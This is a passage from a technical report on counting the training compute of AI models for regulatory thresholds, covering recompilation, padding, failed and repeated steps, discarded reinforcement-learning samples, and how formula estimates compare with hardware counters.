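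A step can also involve several executables. PyTorch's *Troubleshooting recompilations* explains that when a program reads the size of a tensor whose shape depends on the data, PyTorch/XLA must cut the graph there and run the first part early. Operation totals should therefore be based on the number of executions rather than the number of steps.

### What triggers a recompilation

Google's *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit*, a training exercise, lists three common triggers for recompilation: a new shape, a new number format, and a new value for an argument the programmer has marked as fixed. Changing the batch size, context length or precision therefore produces a new executable, but changing only the contents of a batch doesn't.

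JAX can save executables on disk and reuse them after a restart. According to JAX's *Persistent compilation cache*, the key for each saved executable depends on the program before optimization, the version of JAX's compiled library, the relevant compiler settings, and the number and layout of the chips. So if engineers upgrade the compiler or move the run to a different number of chips, they get new executables even if the model and data are the same.

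Many recompilations hardly affect the operation count. PyTorch's compiler treats ordinary numbers in a program as constants, so changing the learning rate can trigger a recompilation. MegaCpp's *graph recompilation hell* describes a mixture-of-experts model that kept a running total of dropped tokens as an ordinary integer. Each new value triggered a recompilation, with up to 64 per training step on eight GPUs before the recompilations subsided. The matrix shapes can stay the same across such versions, so their estimates should be almost identical. A new compiler version or chip layout is more likely to change the count, because it can change how much work the compiler repeats or duplicates.

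By default, PyTorch's compiler stops recompiling a function after eight versions and runs new cases uncompiled, according to PyTorch's *Dealing with Recompilations* (2025). A hardware counter still includes the matrix products from those cases because the chip performs them, but a log of compiled code alone would leave them out.

### Compilation and autotuning

Compilation runs mostly on the host's CPUs, and the accelerators may sit idle meanwhile. The Commission's "hardware-based" formula counts any such idle time as computation if the developer takes the duration from a cloud bill and the utilization from a period of steady training.

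Autotuning uses the accelerators. XLA generates some GPU kernels with Triton and has to choose settings for each one, according to OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)*. FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels, has an optional autotuner that runs every candidate the first time an operation is called with a particular shape. NVIDIA's *Autotuning with the DSL* suggests 5–10 warm-up runs and 100–1,000 timed runs for reliable timings of matrix kernels. Hardware counters include these trials, but formula estimates and the compiler estimate for the training step do not.

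Tuning trials add few operations unless they are repeated many times. Suppose every chip in the invented run tuned 20 matrix products of 1.1 trillion FLOP each, with 50 candidates per product and 1,010 runs per candidate. That would take each chip at least 19 minutes and add 1.8 × 10²² FLOP in total, or 0.15% of the counter total of 1.18 × 10²⁵. Repeating the tuning after every restart could make the addition noticeable. Developers can avoid this by reusing saved results, but they have to check for themselves that the results match the compiler version. The trials update no parameters, so they probably fall outside the Commission's total.

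Autotuning trials may not run on the training chips. *CATWILD*, a poster about Google's autotuning system for TPUs, describes one pool of CPUs for compilation and a separate pool of TPUs for trial runs. An auditor who reads only the training cluster's counters would miss that work.

### Sequences of different lengths

Text sequences vary in length, but XLA needs fixed shapes. Without padding, a program that received inputs of every length from 1 to 1,000 would need 1,000 compilations, according to PyTorch. Developers can avoid this by padding every sequence to one maximum length, or by choosing a few fixed lengths, often called buckets, and padding each sequence to the next one up. XLA also supports "bounded" dynamic shapes, which record the real length but still pad the tensor to a maximum.

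PyTorch's own compiler can instead leave a dimension symbolic, so the compiled code uses a variable such as *n* in place of a number. PyTorch's *Dynamic Shapes* gives an example in which inputs of four lengths need four graphs with fixed shapes but only one with a symbolic dimension. By default, PyTorch first compiles for a fixed shape and tries a symbolic one when the size changes. It can reuse the compiled code only if all of the code's conditions, called guards, hold (PyTorch's *Dynamic Shapes Core Concepts*, 2025). A program that treats short and long inputs differently may therefore still need several compiled versions.

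For example, four sequences of 1,100, 2,300, 3,900 and 700 tokens contain 8,000 real tokens in total. Padding each sequence to 4,096 tokens raises the total to 16,384. With buckets of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, two sequences go into each bucket, for a total of 12,288. The table shows how many tokens' worth of work each method includes, ignoring the padding inside the kernels' tiles.

| Treatment | Formula estimate | Framework counter | Compiler estimate | Hardware counter |
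|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding to 4,096 | 8,000 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Buckets of 2,048 and 4,096 | 8,000 | 12,288 | 12,288, from two executables | 12,288 |
| Symbolic length | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000, once someone enters the lengths | 8,000 |

At 420 billion FLOP per token, the invented model's parameter matrices need 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for the real tokens and 6.9 × 10¹⁵ when every sequence is padded to 4,096 tokens. The formula gives the lower figure only if the developer counts real tokens. If the developer takes the token count from the batch shapes, the formula also includes the padding and agrees with the compiler only because both count it.

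Padding increases the operation count proportionally more in attention than in the rest of the model, because attention operations grow with the square of the sequence length. Padding to 4,096 roughly doubles the number of tokens but triples the attention operations, unless the kernel skips the padding.

With a symbolic length, the compiled program has no single cost. yobx's *Computation Cost Inference* documents a tool for models in the ONNX format that returns an expression in such cases, which becomes a number when the user supplies real inputs. For one sequence of *n* tokens in the invented model, with attention over the whole sequence, the expression would be about

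FLOP ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹ · n + 7.9 × 10⁶ · n²

The log must include either the individual sequence lengths or the sums of n and n², where n is the length of each sequence. The four sequences average 2,000 tokens, and using that average for each would understate the attention term by 28%.

Some attention kernels accept sequences packed end to end, without padding. When the program runs with real tensors, the formulas in PyTorch's *flop_counter.py* use the actual sequence lengths. With fake tensors, they use the maximum length for every sequence, which would make the attention count for the four sequences 2.7 times too high if that maximum were 3,900.

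An auditor can check without an accelerator how many times each bucket was executed. Habana's *Handling Dynamic Shapes*, a guide for Intel's Gaudi chips, includes short pseudocode that counts how often each shape occurs in the training data. A tally made with the developer's data loader and random seed should match the log.

### Computation that depends on the data

The amount of useful work can vary even when the shapes are fixed. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may send many tokens to one expert and few to another. One way to keep the shapes fixed is to give every expert the same number of slots, fill the empty ones with padding and drop tokens that don't fit.

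Suppose a router sends each of 8,000 tokens to one of eight experts, and each expert has 1,250 slots. If one expert receives 2,000 tokens, it drops 750 of them. The other seven have room for theirs if the split among them is fairly even. The experts then process 7,250 real tokens, but the chip computes all 10,000 slots, and the framework counter and the compiler estimate both include all 10,000. A formula based on active parameters uses 8,000, which still overstates the real tokens processed because it includes the 750 that were dropped. A grouped matrix multiplication that drops no tokens computes 8,000 rows, plus any tile padding, however unevenly the router distributes them.

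Attention masks have a larger effect on the invented run. Suppose each sequence of 8,192 tokens consisted of four documents of 2,048, and tokens could attend only to earlier tokens in their own document. The run would need only an eighth of the full grid of attention scores. An efficient kernel divides the grid into blocks and skips any block that the mask covers completely. With a context of 2,048, the formula gives 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the run, while a tool that counts the full grid gives 8.7 × 10²⁴.

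Hardware counters count operations only in the blocks that the kernel computes, including partly masked ones. With blocks of 128 × 128, each document needs 136 of 256 blocks, about 6% more than the exact half. Real documents vary in length, so the share changes from batch to batch. The sparsity hint for PyTorch's FlexAttention could correct the count, but it defaults to zero in PyTorch's source code, and a single fixed value would be right only on average.

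Loops are harder still if their length depends on the data. JAX can't compile an ordinary Python loop whose end depends on a value known only at run time. JAX's *Just-in-time compilation* gives an example that raises an error. The programmer can mark the length as fixed, which creates a separate executable for each length, or use JAX's `while_loop`, which creates one executable for all lengths. With `while_loop`, the program has to record the number of iterations.

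This comes up when a model writes its own training data, since nobody knows in advance how long each answer will be. Suppose a simple program generates four answers together and stops when the longest is finished. If the answers have the same lengths as the four sequences above, the loop runs 3,900 times and processes four tokens each time. That is 15,600 tokens processed for 8,000 tokens of text, so a formula based on the text would miss almost half of the work.

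### The execution log

To count the operations in a run, each executable needs a record of its identifier, tensor shapes, number formats, estimated operation count and the number of times it ran. OpenXLA's table of operation statistics is a good template. For each operation, it lists a program ID, the shapes, the number of occurrences and a flag for autotuning. But the table covers only the profiled period, so the training program has to keep the full log.

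Compiler logs provide part of this information. A reply in the GitHub discussion *Is there any way to profile whether there is any unintended jit re-compilation happening?* recommends `jax.log_compiles()`, which prints the name, shapes and formats of each function that JAX compiles, but not how often the compiled function runs. Habana's software can record recompilations in a metrics file.

In JAX, a developer could keep the log by wrapping the training step:

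```python
import hashlib, jax

programs, log = {}, {}

def logged_step(state, batch):
    shapes = str(jax.tree.map(lambda a: (a.shape, str(a.dtype)), batch))
    if shapes not in programs:
        program = jax.jit(train_step).lower(state, batch).compile()
        cost = program.cost_analysis()
        cost = cost[0] if isinstance(cost, list) else cost
        text = program.as_text() or ''
        programs[shapes] = program
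        log[shapes] = {
            'id': hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest(),
            'flops': cost['flops'] if cost else None,
            'runs': 0,
        }
    result = programs[shapes](state, batch)
    log[shapes]['runs'] += 1
    return result
```

The example assumes that the shapes of `state` never change. A production version would also write the log to disk regularly. Each time the program restarted, it would start a new log and record the compiler version, settings and chip layout in it.

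The identifier here is a hash of the compiled program's text. JAX's own cache key has two weaknesses as an identifier. JAX calculates it from the program before optimization, so two executables with the same key could contain different kernels if autotuning chose differently. And if a program uses `custom_partitioning`, the key changes on every run even when the computation is identical. The hash has a limitation too, because JAX doesn't guarantee that the text is a reliable record of the executable. Saving the text with the hash lets an auditor compare two versions when their hashes differ.

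For each executable, the log should also include the number of real tokens, the number of iterations of any loop without a fixed length, and the purpose of the work. Evaluation often runs on the same chips with its own executable. The developer can leave it out of the EU total only if the log shows which executions were evaluation.

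## Failed steps, restarts and discarded work

If the hypothetical run crashed 160 times in 20 days and lost 9 minutes of training each time, its chips would spend 24 hours, or 5% of the run, on steps that don't contribute to the finished model. Hardware counters would record about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for this discarded work, which a formula based on the 18 trillion training tokens would leave out.

### What happens in a crash

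A training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters and everything else needed to resume training. The chips in a large run usually work in lockstep, so one faulty chip can stop the whole job. Engineers or an automatic system then replace the faulty machine, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the steps that came after it.

The repeated steps add to the executed operations, but the wait before them doesn't. PyTorch divides checkpointing overhead into the time to load a checkpoint, the delay from saving, and the computation lost in a failure, and only the last of these adds operations.

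As with pauses for compilation, this idle time can still inflate the total if a utilization figure from steady training is applied to the whole run. If each of the 160 restarts left the chips idle for 10 minutes, they would be idle for 5.6% of the 20-day run. The average OFU of 42% already includes these pauses and gives a total of 1.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OFU during training alone would be 44.5%, and applying that to the full 20 days would give 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

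A compiler estimate includes repeated steps if the execution log counts them and survives the crash. If the program stores the log inside the checkpoint, loading the checkpoint also resets the log, which removes the steps run since that checkpoint was saved. Appending a record of each step to a separate file is safer.

The step numbers in a job's logs show which steps were repeated. NVIDIA's *Goodput measurement* describes a tool that reads these logs and tracks the current step and the highest step so far. After a restart, the current step falls below the highest, and every step until it catches up is a repeat.

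The last step number alone isn't enough to determine how many steps a training run executed. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes the training of a 120-billion-parameter model whose pretraining ran to step 3,009. A save error corrupted the last checkpoint, so the next stage started from step 2,909. That stage ran to step 5,184, but the developers released the checkpoint from step 5,161. The chips therefore executed about 5,284 steps, 123 more than the released checkpoint's step number.

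### Half the checkpoint interval

If crashes are equally likely at any moment, the average crash comes halfway between two checkpoints. With T as the time between checkpoints and M as the average time between failures, this gives

expected loss = number of failures × T / 2

share of the run lost = T / 2M

The invented run saves a checkpoint every 18 minutes and fails every 3 hours, so the share of steps repeated is 18 / 360, or 5%. That is about 56,000 repeated steps, on top of the 1.07 million that survive. The formula estimate for the repeated steps is 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while the counter figure is 5.9 × 10²³ because it includes recomputation and padding. An auditor subtracting lost steps from a counter total should use the counter figure.

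*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the company Lablup on a model trained on 480 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, has data for testing the rule. In the main stage, the program saved a checkpoint every 2.23 hours, so the rule gives an expected loss of 1.12 hours per failure. The measured average for 23 sessions that ended abnormally was 0.98 hours, and the total was 22.6 hours, or 1.7% of the training time. Individual losses ranged from a few minutes to almost three hours, partly because operators ended some sessions just after a checkpoint. The rule therefore gives a reasonable estimate for a long run but is unreliable for a single crash.

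Developers can reduce the loss by saving more often, but each save may hold up training. If a save takes δ, the combined cost is δ/T + T/2M, which is lowest at

T = √(2δM)

If each save took 18 seconds, as Lablup estimated for its main stage, the best interval between saves in the invented run would be 10.4 minutes. Repeated steps would then take up 2.9% of the run instead of 5%, and pauses for saving another 2.9%. Two developers with equally unreliable chips can therefore report different numbers of executed operations if one saves more often.

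Some systems repeat almost no steps after a failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 30 minutes or 100 steps as typical intervals between checkpoints, but the system it describes can save after every step with less than 0.9% overhead. If each failure lost one step, the invented run would repeat only 160 steps.

### Failure rates in recent runs

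The invented failure rate is close to that of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Llama 3's training run had about eight unexpected interruptions a day on the same number of H100s. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate for a newer Meta job, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, the invented run would fail about 94 times and lose 2.9% of its time to repeated steps.

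| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Reported effective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | Over 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Several pods of 8,960 TPUs | Several per hour | 93.4% |
| ByteDance (2025) | 9,600 GPUs | Not given for this run | Up to 97% |
| Meta (2026) | About 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 95–97% |

The percentages in the last column are not comparable, because some include repeated steps. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the TPUs spent 93.4% of the time computing, and that about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks. So only about 89% of the time went into steps that were kept. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless gives 93% as the run's "goodput", defined as the rate of effective progress.

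Wan and colleagues count repeated steps as unproductive, so the roughly 3% of the run that was unproductive in their best case includes both idle time and lost arithmetic. Google Cloud's *Monitor goodput with the ML Goodput Measurement library* also counts only "preserved" progress as goodput. It lists wasted progress separately from start-up and loading time, which is the breakdown an auditor needs.

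General failure rates are a poor substitute for a run's own records. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assumes a failure every 4 to 8 hours on 512 GPUs, but Lablup's run, on almost as many GPUs, averaged 56 hours between failures. Wan and colleagues count tens of thousands of incidents in three months, but across 778,135 jobs rather than in one large run. About 17% of those incidents were manual restarts to change code or data, which a list of hardware faults would not include.

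### When failures come faster than checkpoints

The half-interval rule fails in very large clusters. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, followed by a 10-minute wait. They estimate effective training time at 44%, which excludes the wait but still includes repeated steps. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites typical checkpoint intervals of 100 steps at this scale, or about 33 minutes, so most attempts would crash before reaching the next checkpoint.

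If failures are random, the average computing time needed to complete one interval is

M × (e^(T/M) − 1)

Even if the chips computed for the full 18 minutes between failures, saving 33 minutes of progress would take about 97 minutes of computation, so two thirds of the arithmetic would be discarded. For the invented run, the same expression gives a loss of 4.9%, so the simpler rule is accurate enough.

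Salpekar and colleagues avoid most of this by dividing the cluster into replicas, groups of chips that each train a full copy of the model on part of the batch. When one replica fails, the others continue without it. Their tests suggest that this would raise effective time to 80%. However, steps with a missing replica use less data, so multiplying the number of steps by the full batch size would overstate the number of training tokens. If the invented run had 16 replicas and each failure removed one for 10 minutes, the error would be about 0.3%.

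### Rollbacks after a loss spike

Developers also discard work deliberately. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, sometimes spikes during training. If it doesn't recover, engineers may return to a checkpoint from before the spike and try again with different data or settings. *COPUS* (2026) reports that this happened roughly 20 times during the training of Google's older PaLM model. Each time, the engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the data that had triggered the spike.

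A rollback can discard many more steps than the interval between checkpoints. The largest of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters and was pretrained for 450,000 steps. Its developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, but 40 times they rolled back past the latest one. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, almost 1% of pretraining.

In one training run, the loss began to spike at step 84,114. Training continued to step 84,547 and then resumed from step 82,001. This discarded 2,547 steps, more than 2,100 of which came before the spike. The discarded steps took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, at about 25 billion active parameters and 33.6 million tokens per step.

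Later, spikes kept recurring near step 200,520, and the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times. The developers deliberately allow this so that an engineer will notice the repeated failures and choose an earlier checkpoint. An auditor who assumed one repeat per checkpoint would miss most of these attempts.

The published summary doesn't include enough information to calculate the total discarded work. It gives the share of spikes in the first phase of pretraining that occurred on discarded branches (69%), but not the share of steps. Multiplying the number of rollbacks in each phase by the length of the deepest one gives an upper limit of 36% of the run, which is too high to be useful. The developers have released their training logs, so an auditor could add up the discarded steps. But the step counter restarts between the two phases, so the same step number can refer to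 two different steps.

Engineers at ByteDance also roll back a few steps after changing the training code and repeat them to check that the new code gives exactly the same losses as the old.

### Skipped updates and repeated checks

A training step can also run without changing the model. If a gradient becomes too large for its number format, the program can discard it and move on to the next batch. This is mainly a problem with FP16, which has five exponent bits. As Jouppi and colleagues note, BF16 has eight, which gives it a much wider range.

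The chips complete the forward and backward passes before the program skips an update. The execution log and the hardware counters include this work, and so does the formula if it uses the number of batches the run consumed. All three then overstate the model operations in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal the error, so the program has to record each skipped update. A thousand skipped updates in the invented run would account for about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.09% of the run's total.

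Some developers skip updates when the loss is high. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested a rule that skips any batch whose loss is more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restores an earlier optimizer state. The rule only delayed further spikes, so skipping one batch may not prevent more discarded work later.

Programs can also repeat a step to check the hardware. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious results, in case a chip had silently made an error. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these repeats found a real hardware error. An auditor who looks only for step numbers that go backwards could miss these repeats, because the program may repeat a step under the same number.

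The table shows what each method records.

| Event | Formula, from surviving tokens | Compiler estimate with execution log | Hardware counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps repeated after a crash | Counted once | Every completed execution, if the log survives | Every execution, including the unfinished step |
| Rollback after a spike | Final version only | Both versions | Both versions |
| Skipped update | Included, unless the developer removes its tokens | Included | Included |
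| Abandoned branch | Left out | Included if the branch has a log | Included if someone links its chips to the run |
| Waiting for a restart | No operations | No operations | No training operations |

### Rejected answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material, and the program may discard much of it. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how each answer's score compares with the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

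DAPO discards such groups and replaces them with answers to new prompts. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that it does this only after the model has finished writing, so the chips have already done the computation. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), more than 35% of prompts produced no learning signal. If a share p of groups is useless, the model has to generate 1/(1 − p) times as many to fill a batch, or 1.54 times at 35%.

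Developers may generate far more answers than the batch holds. *ReToolSQL* (2026) draws 12 candidate prompts for each place in the batch and generates 16 answers to each prompt, so it generates 192 answers for a place that holds 16.

Suppose the invented model was also trained with reinforcement learning on 100 billion tokens of its own answers. The table uses the usual 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generation and 6 for training, and leaves out attention and scoring. Rejected answers are assumed to be as long as the others.

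| Answers generated per answer used | Generation (FLOP) | Training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 × 10²² | 4.2 × 10²² | 5.6 × 10²² |
| 1.54 | 2.2 × 10²² | 4.2 × 10²² | 6.4 × 10²² |
| 12 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²³ |

A formula based on training tokens gives 4.2 × 10²² operations in every row, which leaves out four fifths of the work in the last row. The difference can't be seen from the batch size either. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) compares training methods that fill batches of the same size but reject different groups, so they need different amounts of computation to generate samples.

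A fixed multiplier wouldn't account for the wasted work, because developers can reduce it in several ways. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) proposes skipping unpromising prompts before generation. *Selective Rollout* stops some answers partway through, so the compute they use depends on how many tokens the model has already written. Other methods reuse old answers, and one of them matched the results of heavy oversampling with about 30% as much generation, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). The developer therefore needs to log every generated token, whether or not the model trains on it.

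Synthetic pretraining data needs the same record. *K2-Horizon* reports generating about 10 trillion tokens of it. If a model with 30 billion active parameters generated them all, generation took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter as much as pretraining the largest model, and any rejected text would add to that. Four of the smaller models share one set of pretraining data, so adding their separate totals could count the same generation work four times.

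### Linking counter readings to jobs

Hardware counters on the training chips may miss all the operations used to generate answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a system with separate clusters for generating answers, scoring them and training the model, so a complete count has to include all three.

Counting the operations on every chip the developer owns would include work unrelated to the training run. The developers of *K2-Horizon*, for example, shared their cluster with other projects. Chips also do arithmetic for maintenance. Wan and colleagues once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find GPUs making silent errors. If 1,024 H100s ran such a test for eight hours at an OFU of 42%, their counters would record 1.2 × 10²² FLOP unrelated to training.

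A counter reading shows which chip did the work and when, but not what the work was for, so the operator has to add job labels. Pedersen and colleagues show that this is practical by using the same counters for dashboards of individual jobs. Each label should include the job's start and end times, its chips, the model it contributes to, and whether it was training, generating, scoring, evaluating or testing hardware.

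The auditor needs the start and end time of every step to separate surviving steps from discarded ones, because both belong to the same training job and so have the same job label. If the log records that a run executed steps 82,001 to 84,547 on one day and repeated them the next, the auditor can add up the counter readings from the first attempt and report the total as discarded work. Start and end times can also separate generating answers from training on them when the same chips alternate between the two, provided that each phase is much longer than the interval between readings.

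## Checking one total against the other

When a formula estimate and a counter total differ by 45%, as in the invented run, either could be wrong, or both could be right. NVIDIA's engineers have published the most detailed comparison of the two methods. For isolated matrix products, the counters were usually within 2 percentage points of the correct utilization. In about one in five real training jobs, the two methods differed by more than 10 points.

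### Matrix products with a known answer

A matrix product needs exactly 2MNK operations, so it is a good test of the counters. Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 products with random dimensions for each of seven combinations of chip and number format. They repeated each product for five minutes while a profiler read the matrix-unit activity and the clock speed 10,000 times a second.

The researchers calculated the correct utilization from the known operation count, the elapsed time and the chip's peak rate, and compared it with OFU. They then had Nsight Compute count the operations in one execution, including padding, and corrected OFU for the difference:

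adjusted OFU = OFU × 2MNK / operations counted by Nsight Compute

If a kernel executed 5% more operations than necessary and OFU was 63%, the adjusted OFU would be 63 / 1.05 = 60%. The table shows the average error in percentage points and the share of products with an error of at most 2 points.

| Chip and format | Error before correction | Error after correction | Within 2 points before | Within 2 points after |
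|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 64% | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 44% | 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 73% | 100% |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 86% | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 65% | 100% |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 96% | 100% |
| GB200, NVFP4 (4-bit) | 1.21 | 1.15 | 87% | 95% |

On the H100, padding explains almost all of the error. On the GB200, correcting for padding makes little difference except for TF32, and it slightly increases the error for FP8. After the correction, OFU on the GB200 was about 1 percentage point too low, a shortfall that padding had partly offset. The researchers suspect that reading the counters so often caused the shortfall, but they don't report testing this. At an OFU of 42%, an error of 1 percentage point changes the total by 2.4%.

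The adjusted figure is correct only if the busy cycles and clock speed imply the same number of operations as Nsight Compute counts. The test therefore shows that the simple readings agree with the detailed profiler. Both are NVIDIA tools, but the matrix dimensions and elapsed time don't depend on either, so anyone with an H100 can repeat the experiment.

This is still an easy test, because each product ran alone, in one number format, and the profiler took readings far more often than a fleet monitor does.

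### 608 training jobs

For a more realistic test, Pedersen and colleagues used 608 training jobs that an internal research group ran on H100s over two weeks in August and September 2025. The jobs came from 26 users and had 80 configurations. Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training framework, calculated the operation count from its formula, and DCGM read the hardware counters every 30 seconds.

The averages were almost identical, at 25.1% for MFU and 25.0% for OFU, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For individual jobs, the two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, and their correlation was only 0.53. OFU includes padding and recomputation, so it should normally be higher than MFU. Equal averages therefore suggest that some of the formulas counted too many operations.

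Correlation measures whether two figures rise and fall together, not whether they are equal, so it is a poor guide for an auditor. If Megatron-LM's formula had left out full recomputation in every job, every MFU figure would be a quarter below the utilization with recomputation counted, but the two could still correlate perfectly.

The gap in percentage points is more useful, but it can make the difference between the two totals look smaller than it is. At an MFU of 25%, a gap of 10 points means the counter total is 40% above or below the formula total, which is more than the European Commission's 30% margin. The last column below therefore divides each group's average gap by its average MFU.

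| GPUs per job | Jobs | Average MFU (%) | Average gap (points) | Gap relative to MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 28.7 | 7.5 | 26% |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 12.2 | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6 | 2.2 | 9% |
| 128 | 48 | 24.3 | 4.5 | 19% |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1 | 9.1 | 45% |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1 | 18.0 | 45% |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9 | 3.6 | 15% |
| 736 | 11 | 24.2 | 3.6 | 15% |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9 | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0 | 4.1 | 12% |
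| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4 | 0.3 | 2% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0 | 2.6 | 11% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11% |

The researchers point out that jobs with at least 768 GPUs had gaps below 5 points. This is encouraging, since regulators care most about large runs, but I would be wary of attributing the small gaps to size itself.

The two totals agreed better for the 64-GPU jobs than for the 1,024-GPU ones. Among the nine largest jobs, which used 5,888 GPUs, MFU varied by only about 0.1 points. If a group contains only one or two model designs, one correct formula is enough to make the totals agree for the whole group.

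The 16-GPU jobs are the strangest, with an average gap of 12.2 points and a standard deviation of only 2.0. Such a small spread looks more like one systematic cause than random noise. The paper doesn't explain the gap or say which figure was higher. If OFU was higher, at about 36%, full recomputation would account for roughly two thirds of the gap. If OFU was lower, at about 12%, the gap would be consistent with a formula that counted twice the correct number of operations.

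The correlation rose to 0.78 after the researchers removed 82 jobs with faulty formulas. The paper's abstract gives this figure for "608 production training jobs", but the figure applies to the remaining 526. Of these, 16.7% (about 88 jobs) still had a gap of more than 10 points.

Before the removal, the share was 21.8% according to one passage and 20.6% according to another, or between 125 and 133 jobs. The known faults therefore account for only about a third of the large gaps.

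### Three faults in the formulas

The largest error was in a group of jobs on 288 GPUs. One of them, which trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, had a reported MFU of 54.27% and an OFU of 25.58%. The reported MFU made it look like one of the most efficient jobs on the cluster.

The model shrank each token's list of numbers from 2,048 to 512 before sending it to the experts, but Megatron-LM's formula used the full width for the experts. The formula therefore treated each expert's matrices as four times their actual size, and its total for the whole model was about three times too high.

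Correcting the formula reduced the MFU from far above the OFU to well below it, at 18.45%. The chips executed 39% more operations than the corrected formula gave. Full recomputation and 4% padding would together produce almost exactly this gap (4/3 × 1.04 = 1.39), but the paper doesn't say whether the job used recomputation.

Newer NVIDIA software accounts for this design. In NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.utils.flops_utils*, the formula for Nemotron models uses the reduced width for the experts that a router selects and the full width for the expert that every token uses. It also counts the layers that reduce and restore the width.

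Other formulas still contain shortcuts. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.utils.flops_formulas* includes a formula that treats half the layers of any mixture-of-experts model as expert layers, which a comment in the code calls a "simplified assumption". The formula's output looks just as precise when this assumption is wrong, so an auditor should read the code.

Another fault affected Megatron-LM's operation count for models that mix several kinds of layer, including attention and Mamba. Mamba layers process text by updating a running summary instead of comparing tokens with each other, but Megatron-LM counted every layer as attention followed by a dense feed-forward part. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this gave an MFU of 24.51%, compared with an OFU of 15.56%.

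The developers then wrote a formula for each type of layer. Later runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs had an MFU of 17.8–18.0% and an OFU of 18.5–18.7%. Padding could explain most or all of the remaining difference of about 4%. These runs are the paper's best evidence that a correct formula agrees with the counters, because the developers made the correction before the runs that tested it.

The remaining case is the image and video model whose reported MFU of 26% left out recomputation. Full recomputation increases the computation in a step from the equivalent of three forward passes to four, so counting it should have raised the MFU by a third, to 34.7%. The researchers report 33%, and rounding can't explain the difference, because even 25.5% would become 34%. The corrected formula probably added less than a whole forward pass, perhaps because the program didn't recompute every part of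 the model.

### Whether the formula is always to blame

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large gaps "consistently traced back to incorrect FLOPs calculations" and not to errors in OFU, but their evidence supports a weaker claim.

They investigated the jobs with the largest gaps, where a serious formula error was most likely, and left about 88 others unexplained. Correcting the mixture-of-experts formula removed most of that job's gap. By the usual definition of MFU, leaving out recomputation isn't an error.

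Some of the unexplained gaps may come from differences in the time periods used, rather than from errors in either count. Megatron-LM divides its operation count by the time spent in the training loop, while OFU is an average over a period that the researchers matched to the job. If that period included some start-up time or a long pause, OFU would be lower even if every operation count was correct. The effect would be largest for short jobs.

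The authors all work for NVIDIA, which sells the chips and makes the counters and monitoring tools. That is a reason to want outside replication. But NVIDIA also develops Megatron-LM, so the authors are criticizing their own company's software when they blame the formulas.

A month-long pretraining run on 6,144 GB200s provides better support for their view. Moment-to-moment readings of MFU and OFU had a correlation of 0.72, which rose to 0.98 when the researchers averaged the readings over each of the run's 174 jobs. The two figures differed by less than 1 point on average. However, all 174 jobs trained the same model, so the result doesn't show that the methods agree across many designs.

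An auditor who finds a large gap should therefore check the formula first, but shouldn't accept the counter total by default.

### The Commission's "Model H"

The European Commission's guidelines contain a much larger discrepancy. "Model H", an example in the annex, is a language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 hours of training on 80-gigabyte H100s. Using a peak of 989 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50%, the Commission estimates its training compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

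The annex doesn't name the model, but the details match the model card for Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, which lists 370,000 GPU hours on the same type of chip. The card also gives the exact size, 1.23 billion parameters, and the amount of pretraining data, up to 9 trillion tokens. The Commission's other method therefore gives

6 × 1.23 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

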